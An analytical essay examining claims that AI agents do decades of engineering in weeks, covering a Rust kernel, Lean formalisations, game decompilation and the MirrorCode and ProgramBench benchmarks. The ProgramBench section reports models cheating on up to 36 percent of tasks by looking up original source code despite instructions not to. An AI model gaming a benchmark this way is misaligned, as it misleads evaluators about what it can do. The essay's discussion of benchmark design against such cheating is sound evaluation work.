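In the summer of 2026 the security specialist Matt Suiche asked AI to rewrite the Windows kernel in Rust. Claude Fable 5 planned the kernel, wrote about 5,100 lines in 27 files and had it running in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, after 38 minutes of active work. The kernel passed all 14 of its tests. These figures come from the transcript of the work. Suiche wrote his account, *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, in the voice of an AI agent, so readers may want to discount some of its praise.

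This first version could not run any outside program. Suiche then switched to Claude Opus 4.8 because Fable 5's safety filters tended to interrupt security-related work. Opus 4.8 spent eight days on the project, much of it debugging, and wrote about 7,400 lines in new files and made about 1,290 edits. By the end, the kernel could load unmodified Windows drivers, which let an operating system control hardware, and run three small Microsoft utilities, including one that sorts text. The Windows command prompt started but could not carry out arbitrary commands.

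The headline spread widely, and a sceptic, Maxime Chevalier, asked whether a model could output enough text for a kernel in 38 minutes, and how many times anyone could compile and start one in that time. Suiche replies in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* that the model wrote about 407,000 tokens. That is between 130 and 180 a second, depending on which minutes count as active, which is fast but believable. The kernel starts in about eight seconds, so a dozen attempts would take under two minutes. The model needed few attempts because it had already tested the most delicate parts separately and fixed two timing bugs in them.

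This answers Chevalier's questions, but the same reply contradicts most of what the headline suggested. The real Windows kernel has millions of lines, and Suiche says his "is not Windows". The model passed tests it had written itself, and nobody had yet run the tools that search systematically for bugs that make kernels crash.

Suppose the real kernel had only two million lines. The 38-minute version would be a quarter of one percent of its size. At that speed, a single agent would write two million lines in about ten days, which makes "decades in weeks" sound easy. But during the next eight days new code arrived at about 925 lines a day, and at that rate two million lines would take six years. Neither figure is a forecast, because the two rates come from different models and a large team of agents could work in parallel. Still, the slower rate is probably a better guide to how long a kernel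 that runs real programs would take.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can also be a piece of software. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, each step of a proof is code, and a checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from what came before. Turning an ordinary proof into such code, which mathematicians call formalising it, is slow because published proofs leave out whatever an expert reader can fill in, whereas Lean requires every step. Formalised proofs are useful for testing premise 1 because a proof of the right statement is either complete or incomplete, so it cannot "kind of work".

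In August 2026 AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. A group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been formalising the theorem since 2024, which people expected to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. They produced about six billion tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

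The first attempts failed after some early progress, when the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had built. It keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next and look up what others have proved. Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

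On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed another one to three weeks to finish one major part of the argument, but they finished it that evening. They built on a lot of existing work, following a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof and adapting 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. Buzzard called the result "extraordinary" and thought it robust enough for others to build on. It is not yet tidy enough for inclusion in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

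Two months later, the company Axiom Math finished a larger project, formalizing the theorem that lists all the finite simple groups. A group, in mathematics, is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same as before. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and ended up with about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

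This has more lines of code than the Linux kernel or Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, as *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, points out. The comparison means little because machine-written Lean is wordy. For example, about 2.5 million of the Fermat proof's 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate.

People played a bigger part here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the blueprint that they gave the agents at the start. The work still went beyond copying, because the formal proof had to depart noticeably from the published one in 34 places. It also exposed many misprints and other small errors. The most serious problem was a false step in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According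 to 虎嗅网, the AI worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem, using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

Two years earlier, in a November 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a contributor to the Lean community's forum had proposed this feat as a standard challenge for AI. The contributor wrote that getting people to formalise the classification would be "hopeless" because the proof is so long. But they did not think the task would take a superintelligence, and thought AI might do a decent job of it soon, because the arguments are long rather than deep and need much less machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem.

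The speed still surprised specialists. By August 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University had spent about seven months using AI to formalise four theorems on the way to the classification. One member thought the whole proof was still very far off, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 3 September 2026). Axiom announced the whole proof less than eight weeks later.

In early November the company followed it with a formal version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that hundreds of mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives its length as about 7,500 pages of text and 16 million lines of code. This is less code than the classification needed, but the task was harder in one way. The proof of a single theorem only has to be correct, while a reference library also needs parts that other people can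 use and definitions that fit together across thousands of pages.

### Rebuilt games and office programs

Decompiling a game means reconstructing its source code from the finished program. Hobbyists do this to run old games on new machines, modify them or look for glitches. The strictest version, called matching decompilation, requires the new source code to compile into the same bytes as the original, which gives an agent an unusually exact test of its work.

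On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked and shared projects to reverse-engineer video games, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator, known as Encounter. Encounter wrote that reverse-engineering a moderately sized game used to take a group of active contributors years, but that it had become far quicker with models like GPT-6 Astra and the right guidance. Encounter added that it had become impossible to keep track of which projects people were leading and which AI was doing.

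The examples in TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* include GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo, all of which reached major milestones within a few weeks. Another developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 Call of Duty game from the finished program. These look like years of work done in weeks, and in the last case they may be. But volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the projects in the headlines, and AI mostly completed the final stretch. (That stretch was where such projects used to stall for good, so completing it is worth something.)

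Quality varied too. Encounter complained of "opportunists" who took code that volunteers had painstakingly reconstructed and rushed out barely working versions of the games. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports the complaint that "bad actors" were abusing the volunteers' open code. The same few weeks produced both byte-for-byte matches, which are strong evidence that a reconstruction is right, and games that merely start and look familiar, which are much weaker evidence.

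Commercial office and design programs come closest to the case people usually have in mind. In October the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a set of AI-written programs that compete with seven of Adobe's best-known applications, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, presents it as one person's free alternative to all of Adobe's Creative Cloud. Photoshop has been on sale since 1990, so a true equivalent would reproduce decades of software development in a very short time.

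ArtCraft did not fully match Adobe's software. The education writer Downes (2026), in *Software is over*, tried its copy of Lightroom, Adobe's program for organising and editing photographs, and found that it could not import the raw files from his camera. Handling raw files is a large part of what photographers use Lightroom for. The project aimed for full parity with Adobe within a month, but Downes thought it might take longer, perhaps even a year. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* also reports "some big problems". Koebler describes the Adobe clones, and similar ones of Microsoft Office, as "mostly-functional", which is a fair description of software that handles common tasks but fails at many others. Even a year would be extremely fast for one developer. But much of the work on an old program may have gone into its less common features, so a clone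 with 90 percent of the features could still have far more than 10 percent of the work left.

### Which projects did decades of work in weeks

A project literally compresses decades into weeks only if its result matches the human product and people needed, or would probably have needed, decades to do the same job.

| Project | Time | Agents and cost | Lines of code | Match with the human product | Decades into weeks? |
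|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 agents, just under $20,000 | 100,000 | Partial: inefficient output, needs GCC for some steps | No |
| FastRender browser | 1-week run in a 3-week project | About 2,000 agents at peak | Over 1 million | Partial: display faults, JavaScript off | No |
| One-agent browser | 3 days | 1 agent and 1 programmer | 20,000 | Partial: displays basic pages | No |
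| Windows-like kernel | 38 minutes, then 8 days | 407,000 output tokens for the first version | 5,100, then 7,400 in new files | Slight: runs a few small programs | No |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens of agents, 6 billion output tokens | 13 million | Complete | No: years into days |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens of agents, 31 named contributors | 43.1 million | Complete, with repairs | Yes, for the formalising |
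| Rebuilt games | Weeks, often after years of volunteer work | 17 agents in one case | — | From exact to barely working | No |
| Adobe clones | — | 1 developer using AI | — | Partial: important features missing | No |

Only the classification of finite simple groups clearly qualifies as decades of human work. Mathematicians spent about half a century finding the proof. They announced it as complete in 1983 and closed a remaining gap in 2004 with another 1,221 pages, as 虎嗅网 recounts. The agents started from the existing proof and formalised it in 24 days. No human team has ever formalised it, so there is no human time to compare with theirs.

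韩 reports that 15 people took six years to formalise one early part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem. That is at most 90 person-years for a proof that originally filled 255 pages. At the same rate, 15,000 pages would take roughly 5,300 person-years, or 53 years for a team of a hundred. This estimate is probably too high, since the 15 people probably did not all work full-time and later parts would go faster once the groundwork existed. But even if it is ten times too high, a team of 25 would still have needed about two decades. The Stacks Project could be a second case by the same reasoning, if the agents wrote it in weeks.

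The phrase "decades of engineering in weeks" is literally true of at least one project, but the agents had a nearly complete human solution to follow and a checker that rejected every false step. Very few large programs are built with both.

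## Controlled tests of rebuilding whole programs

The makers of a public project choose what to build and decide when it is finished, and they rarely announce failed attempts. In a controlled test, somebody else picks the programs in advance, gives every AI the same information and budget, and scores the results with checks the AI has not seen. Two large tests of this kind appeared in 2026, both of which have AI agents rebuild whole programs. They give direct evidence about premise 1 of the compression argument, that the AI's product matches what people built. The premise now often holds, or nearly holds, for programs that one person could rebuild in weeks or months. There is much less evidence that it holds for larger programs.

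### How MirrorCode works

*MirrorCode* consists of 25 existing programs, including compression tools, cryptography tools and software for biologists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. All the programs run from a command line, where the user types a command and the program prints text in reply, so checking a copy only requires comparing its output with the original's.

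The agent receives the program's documentation, some example inputs, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no source code and no internet connection. Suppose the program sorts lists of names. The documentation may not cover where "de Souza" goes or what happens to a blank line, but the agent can run the original on a list that contains both to find out. It can test any input as often as it likes. It has to work out what the program does from the results, then design and write a new one.

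During the work, the agent can also score its program on a set of visible tests. It could easily cheat by writing a program that just stores the right answers to these tests. Epoch AI therefore holds back some of the tests, 34 percent on average, and a program that only stores answers will fail them. The final scoring runs on a separate system that lacks the original program, so a program that merely calls the original fails too. Epoch AI also told some agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

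Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and an agent solves the task only if its program passes all of them. The new program's output has to be identical to the original's, including error messages. In one way this is stricter than users need, because a copy that corrected a spelling mistake or fixed a bug would fail.

MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. Many software benchmarks allow between $1 and $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. The current MirrorCode leaderboard allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt. Under earlier rules, which set no time limit, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

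### Gotree in 14 hours

Epoch AI's most detailed case is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

At 40 working hours a week, the engineer would need between 80 and 680 hours:

80 / 14 ≈ 6 and 680 / 14 ≈ 49.

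The AI was therefore about 6 to 49 times as fast. The speedup in calendar time is larger, between 24 and 204 times, because the AI works through nights and weekends. The same 14 hours of work could be reported as a sixfold or a two-hundredfold speedup.

The best AI-written versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command that edits date annotations. Under the strict rule, no AI has solved gotree, but Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect. That seems fair, since most biologists would probably never notice the difference. The same error rate would matter more in other software, such as payroll, where one wrong payslip in 2,001 would mean about 50 mistakes a month at a company with 100,000 employees.

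### Which programs the agents could not rebuild

Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run, according to the paper on MirrorCode quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Four more had a run that passed over 99 percent of the tests, and the last four never reached that level. The agents did worst on ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. They also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that checks whether emails are genuine. These programs may be hard because they apply so many separate rules. A code formatter has to make the same layout decisions as the original for any Python program a user might give it, and nobody can try all of those.

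Counting a program as solved after one perfect run is generous, since an agent may have failed on other attempts. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports lower average solve rates at the launch in June 2026: 56 percent for Opus 4.7, 44 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90 percent of the tests. Epoch AI thought the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

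These two accounts differ on the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, but according to the passage that Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. The most likely explanation is that pkl resembles gotree, where the AI's version was good enough to call a success but missed a perfect score. If so, the agents nearly reproduced a program almost four times as long as gotree.

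Newer models have since overtaken all the models that produced these scores. The scores also cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's current leaderboard, which excludes the small programs that every model could rebuild.

Clark thinks the agents' programming skill matters less than their ability to learn how an unfamiliar system works just by trying things. He suggests that AI systems might one day build their own industrial civilisation "merely by having black box access to our own". But a command-line program is unusually easy to learn about in this way. It usually responds within a second, costs almost nothing to run, and can be run thousands of times without harm. An agent learning how a steelworks operates could not test every combination of settings.

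### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on a similar task with 200 programs. They range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million. The median program has 8,635 lines and 22 contributors, and is nearly eight years old. They include the database SQLite, the interpreter for the web language PHP, and the video tool FFmpeg. As in MirrorCode, the agent has no internet access and gets only documentation and a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. It can write the new version in any language.

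Writing tests for 200 programs by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used an AI agent that could read the original source code. The agent ran each program on many inputs, recorded the results as tests, checked which lines of code the tests had not reached, and wrote more tests to reach them. The researchers then discarded any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran about 80 percent of the original's lines on average, compared with 57 percent for the developers' own tests.

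When the paper appeared in May 2026, no model had fully rebuilt a single program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on six programs (3 percent of the total). Less than a week later, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) announced the first full rebuild. GPT-5.5 had solved the same task at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

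By 19 November the best model had fully rebuilt 38 of the 200 programs. The table gives the leading results from *ProgramBench* (2026), a leaderboard that Vals AI, an independent testing company, runs with the original time and step limits.

| Model | Programs fully rebuilt | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% |
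| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% |

Fable 5.2 took about two hours and $47 per program, so its attempts at all 200 cost less than $9,400. The number of programs on which the best model passed 95 percent of the tests rose from six to 130 in six and a half months.

The two Claude models fully rebuilt several times as many programs as GPT-6 Astra, although the average shares of tests passed are close together. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a program has 770 tests and that the AI's version passes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of passing them all is *p* multiplied by itself 770 times:

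0.995⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 2% and 0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 46%.

Cutting the error rate from five in a thousand to one in a thousand makes a perfect score over twenty times as likely. Real failures are not independent, since one missing feature can cause dozens of them, but the effect is similar. The rise from 0 to 38 could therefore reflect a steady fall in small mistakes rather than a sudden new ability.

The looser standard, passing 95 percent of tests, can be too lenient. With 770 tests, a version can meet it and still fail 38, which might be all the tests of one feature. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how much of a program works.

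### Why one model scored both 56 percent and zero

Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench, although both benchmarks count only perfect scores. Program size is probably not the main reason for the difference, because half of the programs in ProgramBench have fewer than 8,700 lines, and gotree has nearly twice that.

A bigger difference is that MirrorCode gives the agent visible tests to practise on, while ProgramBench gives it none. An agent working on gotree in MirrorCode can find out within minutes that 300 tests still fail and fix the causes. In ProgramBench, the agent has to think of every check itself and compare its program with the original case by case, so any mistake it doesn't check for goes unfixed.

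The agents also stopped early. ProgramBench allows six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98 percent of the first runs the agent submitted its program before reaching either limit. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 on gotree. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step, and in about 40 percent of its runs it never went back to change a file. As Yang and colleagues conclude, the limits did not hold the models back, so the first scores partly measured how soon the models stopped. Newer models work for longer. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 4.7 spent an average of 54 minutes per program and Fable 5.2 just over two hours.

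ProgramBench may also be unfair in places. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented features, but some critics say the benchmark tests two undocumented commands in seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. An agent could hardly be expected to guess that such commands exist. The paper also gives no human scores, and almost nobody could rebuild SQLite in six hours without seeing its code. The zeros of May 2026 therefore showed that the models were not yet superhuman at this task, not that they were worse than people.

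Both benchmarks let the agent run the finished program, which people developing new software can't do. SWE-AGI, another benchmark from 2026, has agents build software from written standards instead. The agent can't check how a finished program handles a strange input, so where the standard is ambiguous, it has to decide what the writers meant, as the people who wrote the first web browsers did.

Blocking the internet turns out to matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with four models that had internet access and instructions not to cheat. A panel of AI judges decided that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36 percent of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 percent and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 percent, mostly by looking up the original source code. These figures are rough, since the judges disagreed with one another on about half of the cases. Still, they are a good reason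 to be wary of any rebuilt program whose makers gave the agents internet access and did not check what they had looked up. (The models may also remember some of the code from training, which no sandbox can prevent.)

### What a perfect score leaves open

A program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that nobody tested. If it fails on a fraction *f* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *f* equals 3/*n*. After a program passes 700 held-out tests, an error rate of 0.4 percent is therefore still just plausible. If the program runs a million times a day, that would be 4,000 errors a day. The true rate could well be much lower, but it could also be higher, because tests are not a random sample of what users do, and test authors are least likely to think of the strangest inputs.

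The computer scientist David Bau has described a related problem, in which code passes its test without implementing the rule that the test is supposed to check. Leap years are a simple example. A year divisible by four is a leap year, unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. If the tests cover only the years from 1990 to 2030, code that just checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass them all, but it will wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year.

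Held-out tests don't help here if they come from the same forty years. They catch a program that has memorised answers, but they may miss one that has learned a slightly wrong rule. An agent with access to the original program could discover the mistake if it thought to try the year 2100.

Neither benchmark's pass mark depends on how fast the new program runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a perfect score could be orders of magnitude slower than the original, or use far more memory. This matters for many of the programs in their collection, such as FFmpeg and SQLite, which people use partly because they are fast. A video converter that is orders of magnitude slower than FFmpeg would not be a useful replacement for it.

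### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A program's maintainers have to read its code, fix it and add to it for years. They can reject a change that works because it is in the wrong place, repeats existing code or will cause trouble later. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The agents in that study were already old by then, so the share may well be smaller today. However, the study covered fixes to existing programs, whereas writing a whole program gives an agent many more chances to make a bad design decision.

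A more recent benchmark builds this kind of judgement into its scores. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects wrote detailed criteria for what they would accept. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the essential criteria, and otherwise earns a weighted score on the whole list. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent, while Gemini 4 Argon managed 26.3 percent. (These are average scores, so they do not mean that maintainers would have accepted 45.5 percent of Opus 5.5's solutions.)

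The previous version of the benchmark had easier tasks. On average, the model solutions for the new version change 89 percent more lines in 67 percent more files, and the surrounding programs are 25 percent larger. Opus 5.5's score fell by 9 points between the two versions, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell by 21. This fits the idea that quality suffers as tasks grow, but Cognition also raised its standards, so it is hard to know how much of the fall is due to task size.

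Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has some interest in a test that shows other companies' models falling short, but its description of their weaknesses is plausible. It finds that models have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints, and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. A test that compares a program's output with the original's would not reveal any of these weaknesses.

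Messy code may not matter for premise 1 when the program is a small tool like gotree, because users never see the code and an AI that can rebuild the program in a day can throw it away and start again. This argument is less convincing for a large program, where starting again takes a lot of work and every rebuild risks new errors. Agents also have to work with the code they have written, and Carlini's agents often broke their code when they extended it. Twenty years of maintenance is evidence that people can keep changing a program, and a program rebuilt in two hours lacks that evidence.

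### Why more lines can mean worse code

Nearly every announcement of a large AI project includes a line count, but a program can easily become longer and worse at the same time. Suppose 40 commands in a toolkit need to read dates. A careful programmer writes one 30-line function and adds one line to each command to call it, for 70 lines. A careless programmer copies the 30 lines into every command, for 1,200. Both versions pass the same tests, but if the date code has a bug, the careful programmer fixes it once, while the careless one has to fix it in 40 places and will probably miss a few.

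Agents can easily duplicate code, because an agent that sees only part of a large program may not know that the function it needs already exists. When hundreds of agents work at once, several may write the same function. Replacing the repeated code with shared code normally makes a program shorter. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) gave AI models this task, with the goal of making code "more modular and compact". A team of agents that did this well might delete more lines than it wrote, so measuring progress by line count would make the team appear to have gone backwards.

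A low line count doesn't guarantee quality either. In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compared the original programs with AI versions that passed at least 75 percent of the tests. The AI versions had a median of 1,173 lines and the originals 3,068. Some of this difference may be a real improvement, and some comes from the models' frequent use of Python, which tends to need fewer lines. But a version that fails a quarter of its tests may also be short because parts are missing. The models put most of their code into a few files (a median of three, compared with 15 in the originals) and wrote fewer, longer functions. Many programmers would find such code harder to change.

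The line count can also depend on what is counted as part of the program. MirrorCode includes a tool called qsv_select, which picks out and reorders the columns of a table. Its listed size is 87,000 lines, more than five times that of gotree, which has over 40 commands. Presumably most of those lines belong to the larger toolkit that qsv_select comes from, so comparing the two by length would probably exaggerate how hard qsv_select is to rebuild.

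Even an accurate line count can overstate the labour in a rebuild. At the earlier rates of 5,000 to 25,000 finished lines a year, gotree's 16,000 lines would take 33 to 166 weeks to write, but Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding it would take 2 to 17 weeks. The difference is probably partly because the yearly rates are too low for a program like this and partly because rebuilding is quicker than writing the first version. Whatever the reason, a headline that used those rates to convert gotree's lines into labour would exaggerate what the AI did by a factor of at least two, and perhaps far more.

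### The size of program for which the premise holds

How far premise 1 holds depends on the size of the program and on what counts as a match. If a match means the same output on nearly every test, the premise is often true for command-line programs of up to about 16,000 lines, and may be true for one program of 61,000 lines. For a program picked at random from ProgramBench, Fable 5.2 has about a one in five chance of passing every test and nearly a two in three chance of passing 95 percent of them. Its chances would probably be better if it could see the tests and had a bigger budget.

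FFmpeg is a much harder case. Yang and colleagues put it at 486,000 lines, or 19 to 97 person-years of work at the same yearly rates. In May it was among the programs they described as out of reach, along with the PHP interpreter. They also found that all the models tended to have trouble with the same programs, so the 73 on which Fable 5.2 still falls short of 95 percent probably include many of the largest. If a match also has to be as fast as the original and as easy to maintain, there is hardly any controlled evidence for the premise for programs of any size.

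The speedup in these tests is surprisingly close to the one in the claim about decades and weeks. Doing 17 weeks of work in 14 hours is a 204-fold speedup in calendar time, and doing twenty years of work in three weeks is about a 350-fold one. But the tests involve far less work. Seventeen weeks is about a third of a person-year. A team of 30 working on a program for twenty years would put in 600 person-years, more than 1,800 times the work of gotree, and all of the pieces would have to work together.

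## Copying an existing program and creating a new one

Suppose an agent did match a program that took people 600 person-years to develop. Under premise 2 of the compression argument, that the labour people spent measures the difficulty the AI overcame, the agent would get credit for all 600. But the people who wrote the original also had to find out what it should do, and the agent could find that out by running it. A fairer comparison is with the time people would need to copy the same program, which would usually be less than the original took, and sometimes much less.

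### Where the years go

Yang and colleagues report that the programs in ProgramBench have a median length of 8,635 lines, a median age of nearly eight years, and a median of 646 recorded changes, or about one every four or five days. These are separate medians, so they don't describe any single program. A programmer who finishes 5,000 to 25,000 lines a year would write 8,635 lines in 4 to 21 months. A program's age therefore mostly reflects how long people have kept wanting changes to it, since writing the present code would take only a small part of the eight years. For much of that time, probably nobody was working on the program.

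Some of those changes come from new hardware, as they did with Linux. Linus Torvalds released the first version of the kernel in September 1991, after a few months of work. It had about 10,000 lines, and version 1.0, released in 1994, had about 176,000. The kernel now has around 40 million lines, and more than half of them are drivers, many for devices that did not exist in 1994. Nobody could have written those drivers in 1991, however fast they worked. An agent rebuilding Linux today would also have to write them, but it would not have to wait thirty years for manufacturers to release the devices.

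Even at work, developers spend most of their time on things other than writing code. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers reported spending about 12 percent of a typical week on communication and meetings, 11 percent on coding, 9 percent on debugging, 6 percent on designing new systems and 5 percent on reviewing colleagues' code. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) found that coding took more of their time, between 18 and 20 percent. Meetings may take more time than either survey suggests if informal ones are included. According to *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020), developers spent about two hours a day in meetings and ad hoc conversations, more than half of it unplanned. One team in Norway had six daily meetings scheduled with colleagues in Poland.

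If the shares in *Time Warp* applied to the 600 person-years, coding would account for 66 of them, and coding, debugging and design together for 156. A lot of the other 444 went into deciding what the program should do, but whoever copies the program can see many of those decisions in the finished product.

The designers of a calendar program have to decide whether moving one meeting in a weekly series should also move the later ones. The original team may have argued about this for a week, released the wrong answer, collected complaints for a year and then rewritten the feature. Someone copying the program can find the answer by moving a meeting and seeing what happens.

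### What the copier starts with

Someone copying a program knows from the start that it is possible and that somebody wants it. The original team had to find out both, and may have tried several designs that failed. The documentation lists the program's features, so whoever copies it also knows what to leave out.

A model can then answer almost any question about behaviour by running the reference program. Yang and colleagues compare this to asking a product manager what the output should be when a user does a certain thing. The four models they studied most closely used between 23 and 34 percent of their actions for such queries. A real product manager would be much less helpful, since she would take longer to reply, would often not know the answer, and might later change her mind.

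Existing tests help even when there is no reference program to run. Early in 2026, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029. He called conformance suites, the public tests that check whether a browser follows web standards, "the cheat code". When FastRender appeared soon afterwards, he wrote that he might have been off by three years.

Tests and exact specifications also let agents work longer. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who developed MirrorCode, explained on Epoch AI's podcast that when a task is specified precisely enough, an agent can check how much it has done and what remains. It can therefore continue long after the record of its work exceeds what the model can process at once. An agent with a vague goal can't measure its progress this way.

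A detailed plan can serve a similar purpose. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how the startup Resolution formalised the resolution of singularities, a theorem in algebraic geometry. A researcher and some agents first wrote a 112-page plan, divided into small steps that closely followed the published mathematics. Other agents then carried it out in about a week, producing roughly 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000. These agents needed little further guidance, partly because mathematicians had already worked out nearly every step.

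### How much faster people copy

In 1982 the new company Compaq copied IBM's personal computer. Most of the machine consisted of parts that anyone could buy. The exception was the BIOS, the basic software that starts the computer and connects its hardware to the operating system. Compaq spent $1 million on reverse-engineering it, according to This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones*. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion describes IBM's original as a rushed one-year project. He and two colleagues founded Compaq in February 1982 and announced their computer that November, so the copy took them about nine months, or three quarters of IBM's time. (It was also portable, which IBM's was not, so they did some inventing as well.)

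Three quarters is fairly typical. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Mansfield reports on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing the original and took about 70 percent as long. For about half of the products, though, imitation took either less than 40 percent as long as the original development or longer than it. About one product in seven was no cheaper to imitate, often because the original company had know-how that the product didn't reveal. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so for those Mansfield relied on estimates from the original companies.

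These figures include factories and marketing, so they probably overstate the cost of copying software. Linux itself began as an imitation of Unix, which was more than twenty years old by then. Torvalds took months to write a small kernel that behaved like Unix. He already knew what such an operating system should do, and his kernel could do far less than the commercial versions of Unix at the time.

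The estimates for gotree suggest an even bigger saving. They imply that an engineer could rebuild it in only 6 to 10 percent of the time it would take to write its 16,000 lines at the usual rates. But Adamczewski says the human times for MirrorCode's tasks are guesses that aren't based on data.

The size of the saving changes what a fast rebuild shows. Doing twenty years of work in three weeks is about a 350-fold speedup over the original team. If human copiers would need 70 percent of the original time, they would take 14 years, and the AI would be about 240 times as fast as they are. If they would need only 10 percent, they would take two years:

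104 weeks / 3 weeks ≈ 35.

Premise 2 is wrong as stated. Correcting it reduces the speedup to 35-fold, a tenth of the headline figure, but that is still very large.

### What the models may remember

AI models have probably read the source code of most well-known open-source programs during training. People who copy programs have long had to worry about seeing the original code, for legal reasons. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* explains how Phoenix separated its engineers into two groups to copy IBM's BIOS. One group read IBM's code and described what the BIOS had to do, and the other, which had never seen the code, wrote a new version from that description. By this standard, a model that read the original code in training belongs with the first, "contaminated" group, even if it has no internet access while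 it works, as was the case for Carlini's compiler.

There is good evidence that models remember some code. *The SWE Bench Illusion* gave models only the description of a bug from a popular benchmark and asked which file contained the bug. The models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time, compared with at most 53 percent for projects outside the benchmark. Some of those answers will have been guesses, since a bug in printing is likely to be in a file with "print" in its name, but it is hard to see why guessing would work so much better on the benchmark's own projects.

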